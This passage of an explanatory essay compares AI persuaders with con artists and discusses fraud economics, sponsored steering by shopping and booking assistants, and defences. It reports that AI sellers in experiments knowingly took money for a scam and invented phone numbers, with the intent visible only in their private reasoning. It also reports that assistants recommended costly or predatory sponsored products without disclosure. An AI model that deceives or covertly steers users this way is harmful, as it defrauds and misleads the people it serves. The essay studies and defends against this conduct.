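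Absurd stories should become rarer too. In the earlier comparison, the plausible email lost money on the 100,000 people who replied but never paid. At two cents each, those people cost only $2,000, so the plausible email makes about $1.2 million and the absurd one $400,000. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan predicted this kind of change in *LLMs and Phishing*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2023.

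Two cents a conversation is probably too low for a long con. Squire's successful frauds typically took three turns and aimed for $70, whereas romance-baiting takes weeks of messages. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, though those interviews ended in 2025. Criminals also need accounts, and the insiders put the price of an identity for a fake profile at $70 to $100. A profile that lasted for 1,000 conversations would therefore add 7 to 10 cents to each. Even at that cost, anyone with more than about a 1 in 17,000 chance of paying would be worth pursuing.

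The model also includes only one fraudster. If thousands pursued everybody, many people would stop answering strangers and the viable share would fall. So far, known AI fraud is a small part of the total. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), Americans filed 22,364 AI-related complaints with the FBI in 2025 and reported losing $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, so the true share could be much higher.

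### Memory, patience and the lack of a body

A con artist learns what the target says during the con. An assistant may also have years of conversations about health, work and family that were unrelated to buying anything. That history leaves users more exposed to a company that wants to sell to them. It matters less with criminals, because scam compounds already keep records, and the AI agent in the week-long trust study needed little memory to succeed.

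An AI system's patience can help people or harm them. The system can explain a pension letter ten times, but it can also spend months trying to persuade a reluctant target. A con artist who did that would have to give up more promising targets.

An AI's lack of a body mostly makes people safer. An app can't sit in a widow's kitchen until she signs, and she can close it without feeling rude. Asking to meet in person should also expose a machine posing as a lover. A video call is a poorer test because, according to Gressel and colleagues, scam compounds now routinely use face-swapping software for brief "verification" calls. But fraud without human workers is harder to police, because there is no compound to raid.

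### Whose motive is it?

People who suspect a con usually ask what the other person stands to gain. An AI system may gain nothing, because the motive belongs to a company or criminal outside the conversation. If the manipulation is accidental, there may be no motive to find.

A con artist knows that he is lying, but an AI persuader may not. In 133 conversations, one of Squire's AI sellers recognised that it might be running a scam and took the money anyway. One seller reasoned that the arrangement seemed legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture. A persuader that doesn't know it is lying may not show the signs of a liar, but people are so bad at reading those signs that losing them probably makes little difference.

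A hidden motive is harder to deal with when nobody has to lie. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests shopping assistants that steer people by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose a platform earns more from a laptop with an excellent screen and a weak battery. Its assistant asks how much the customer cares about the screen and never mentions the battery. The customer answers truthfully, and an unbiased program then recommends that laptop, even though the customer mainly wanted to work on trains. The test was synthetic, so it shows that such steering is possible but not how common it is.

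### The benefit of being known

People lose nothing by telling a con artist nothing, but if they protect themselves from an AI assistant in the same way, they get worse advice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each person wants, while accepting that the same knowledge could make manipulation more precise. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies face a related problem, because the abilities that make an assistant useful can also make its advertising more valuable. It cites a survey in which some users said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation.

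What a model infers about a user can protect them from its sales instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants with instructions to favour certain airlines. Eighteen recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. Jiang and colleagues, however, found sales assistants using customers' money worries as leverage. Information about a customer's finances can therefore help or harm them, depending on the model and its instructions.

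### Millions of users, one set of records

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. If an assistant with that many users led one in a hundred to overpay by $5 each week, those users would together lose $60 million a week, and none would lose enough to make a complaint worthwhile.

But an AI system that talks to millions of people is also easier to test than a con artist. Wu and colleagues had their models repeat the same sale 100 times with different customers, which nobody can make a con artist do. A company that finds a fault can correct it for everyone at once, though it can introduce a new one just as widely.

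AI systems also tend to leave better records than con artists do. Users can show a conversation to a relative, which a customer can't do after a salesman's visit. The company running the system may hold millions of conversations that an auditor could search for patterns, but Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing is hard without access to the system's aims and logs. A criminal who runs a model on his own computers can withhold both.

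Researchers can also partly inspect what happens before a reply. Many models write out their reasoning first. Squire's sellers recognised the scam and took the money in 133 conversations, and in 130 of them only this private reasoning revealed it. A company that monitored the reasoning might catch frauds that look harmless from outside. Outsiders often can't monitor it, because some companies encrypt it. The reasoning may also leave out what produced the reply.

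The company behind an AI persuader also has an address and assets, so users can sue it and regulators can fine it. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting criminals.

### Do the human defences still work?

Nobody has tested most of these defences on people dealing with AI, so the judgements in the table are based on evidence about human persuaders and on the differences above.

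| Defence | Criminal using AI | Company's sales assistant | Accidental manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting known tactics | Useful, since the request for money looks the same | Weak, since sound advice can still steer | Weak, apart from obvious flattery |
| Waiting | Defeats a false deadline but not a long con | Weak if the user keeps talking to the assistant | Weak, since there may be no decision to postpone |
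| Asking a third party | Strong, if the victim asks | Strong, if the third party has no stake | Fairly strong, since friends may notice a change first |
| Checking outcomes | Strong before payment | Good for prices, poor for long-term advice | Slow and hard to judge |
| Legal remedy | Very weak | Fairly strong for large losses | Uncertain, unless the law looks at effects |

Squire's results support both the first and fourth defences against criminals. When the seller went along with the scam, buyers who disliked sending money to strangers paid in 21% of conversations, compared with 87% to 92% for the other buyers. But a name or telephone number reassured these wary buyers. The model Kimi invented a number for 16 of them, and all 16 paid. The buyers were AI models, so unlike a person, they couldn't ring the number. Insisting on payment on delivery is safer because it works whoever the seller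 is. Three of the models agreed to it in 85 of their 90 conversations with wary buyers.

Spotting tactics is much less useful with an AI sales assistant than with a con artist. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate, balanced answer can still steer someone towards what an advertiser wants. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22% of shoppers noticed any bias when the chatbot was selling without instructions to hide it. Those who noticed usually identified the sponsored books correctly. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of shoppers who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points.

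Users can sometimes stop an AI from steering them without detecting that it is doing so. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a short instruction to the user's request removed the bias towards sponsored products in all 12 models tested. The instruction helps less when the sponsored product is harmful, or when a table comparing laptops leaves out battery life.

Waiting helps against a human seller partly because the seller goes away. The customer calms down and perhaps talks to somebody, and the seller has to decide whether another visit is worthwhile. An assistant is still there the next day. It may remember the objection and have a better answer, and trying again takes it little effort. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an assistant that raises the subject daily for 60 days has a 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, chance of succeeding, compared with 2% for a salesman who visits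 once. Real people might become more resistant or more irritated with each attempt, so the true figure could be far lower. A delay protects people much better if they spend it away from the persuader, which is difficult when they need the same assistant for their work.

A third party also has to be independent. Someone who doubts one chatbot may ask another, which could run on the same model. A different model may give a different answer. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive sponsored flight 83% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so 28% of the time. A sensible friend who gains nothing from the sale is still a better person to ask about a large decision.

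Wu and colleagues found that models often failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. American law already bans deceptive advertising, so a company that deployed such an assistant might be breaking the law. Rules that require intent are harder to apply to accidental manipulation, so the European Union's ban on systems that have a manipulative effect could matter more.

### AI as a guardian

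AI can also help guard people against fraud. A phone or email program could read every message, while a daughter hears about her father's new girlfriend only when he mentions her. But frauds that build up slowly are hard to detect one message at a time. The safety filters in the study by Gressel and colleagues missed romance-baiting. Those filters mainly check for obvious harm such as hate or threats, so a program designed to follow a whole relationship might do better.

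Some AI guardians talk to criminals instead of to targets. SC Media's *Black Hat, Phishing, AI benefits/risks* describes a system of fake victims that tracked more than 1,000 scam conversations, which lasted seven or eight days on average. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a similar system over five months of contact with real scammers. Such systems can identify the bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets that fraudsters use, and blocking one account could protect many people. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models the contest between these systems and scammers who look for signs that a victim is fake.

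Wasting a fraudster's time becomes less effective as conversations get cheaper. In the targeting example, about 21,000 decoys would wipe out the human fraudster's profit if he pursued them all. If each conversation cost two cents, it would take 99 million. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) therefore proposes giving the fraudster's AI harmless tasks that use a lot of computing power, to make each conversation more expensive.

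An assistant that advises the target directly could be more useful, since it could notice that the "investment platform" appeared only last month and suggest calling a relative. But it would have to be willing to disappoint people. A model trained to please may tell a victim what they want to hear, that their wonderful fiancée is real. A warning can also fail when the recipient is another AI system. In one of Squire's conversations, the seller gave a genuine warning, and the AI buyer dismissed it as an attempt to hijack its instructions.

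The bigger problem is who controls the adviser. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 recommended a harmful sponsored service, such as a predatory loan, in 71% of relevant cases. A company that earns money from such recommendations has less reason to make its assistant object to them. A bank that must refund fraud victims has a better reason to stop scams, but not to warn customers about its own expensive products. Paying for an adviser by subscription removes some of these conflicts, as long as the adviser earns nothing from what the user buys. But even an honest adviser must read private messages to protect the user, so it builds a detailed model of the user that a dishonest one could exploit.

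### Is the comparison misleading?

Few scholars seem to have argued directly against comparing AI with con artists, but some accounts of AI imply that the comparison is misleading. A con artist intends to deceive, whereas Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, so "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, describes its output better than "lies". Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. Both accounts are reasons not to assume that a persuasive sentence comes from a schemer. They are less reassuring to a buyer, because some of Squire's models reasoned that they were only role-playing and still took the money.

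*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) offers a different comparison, to an adviser with a conflict of interest. It argues that developers owe users loyalty and breach that duty if they put keeping people talking ahead of users' interests. On this view, a conflict can be a breach even if it has done no harm, and correcting one bad behaviour does not remove the conflict. The paper proposes independent reviews of how developers train and evaluate their systems.

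A company's AI assistant is more like the insurance agents in India who recommended the policy with the higher commission than the operators behind "Emily". Most such assistants do useful work, and their makers want customers to come back. The comparison with a con artist still fits a criminal who uses AI to defraud people. Neither comparison fits accidental manipulation well, since the developer may not want to deceive anyone and may not know what the system has learned to do.
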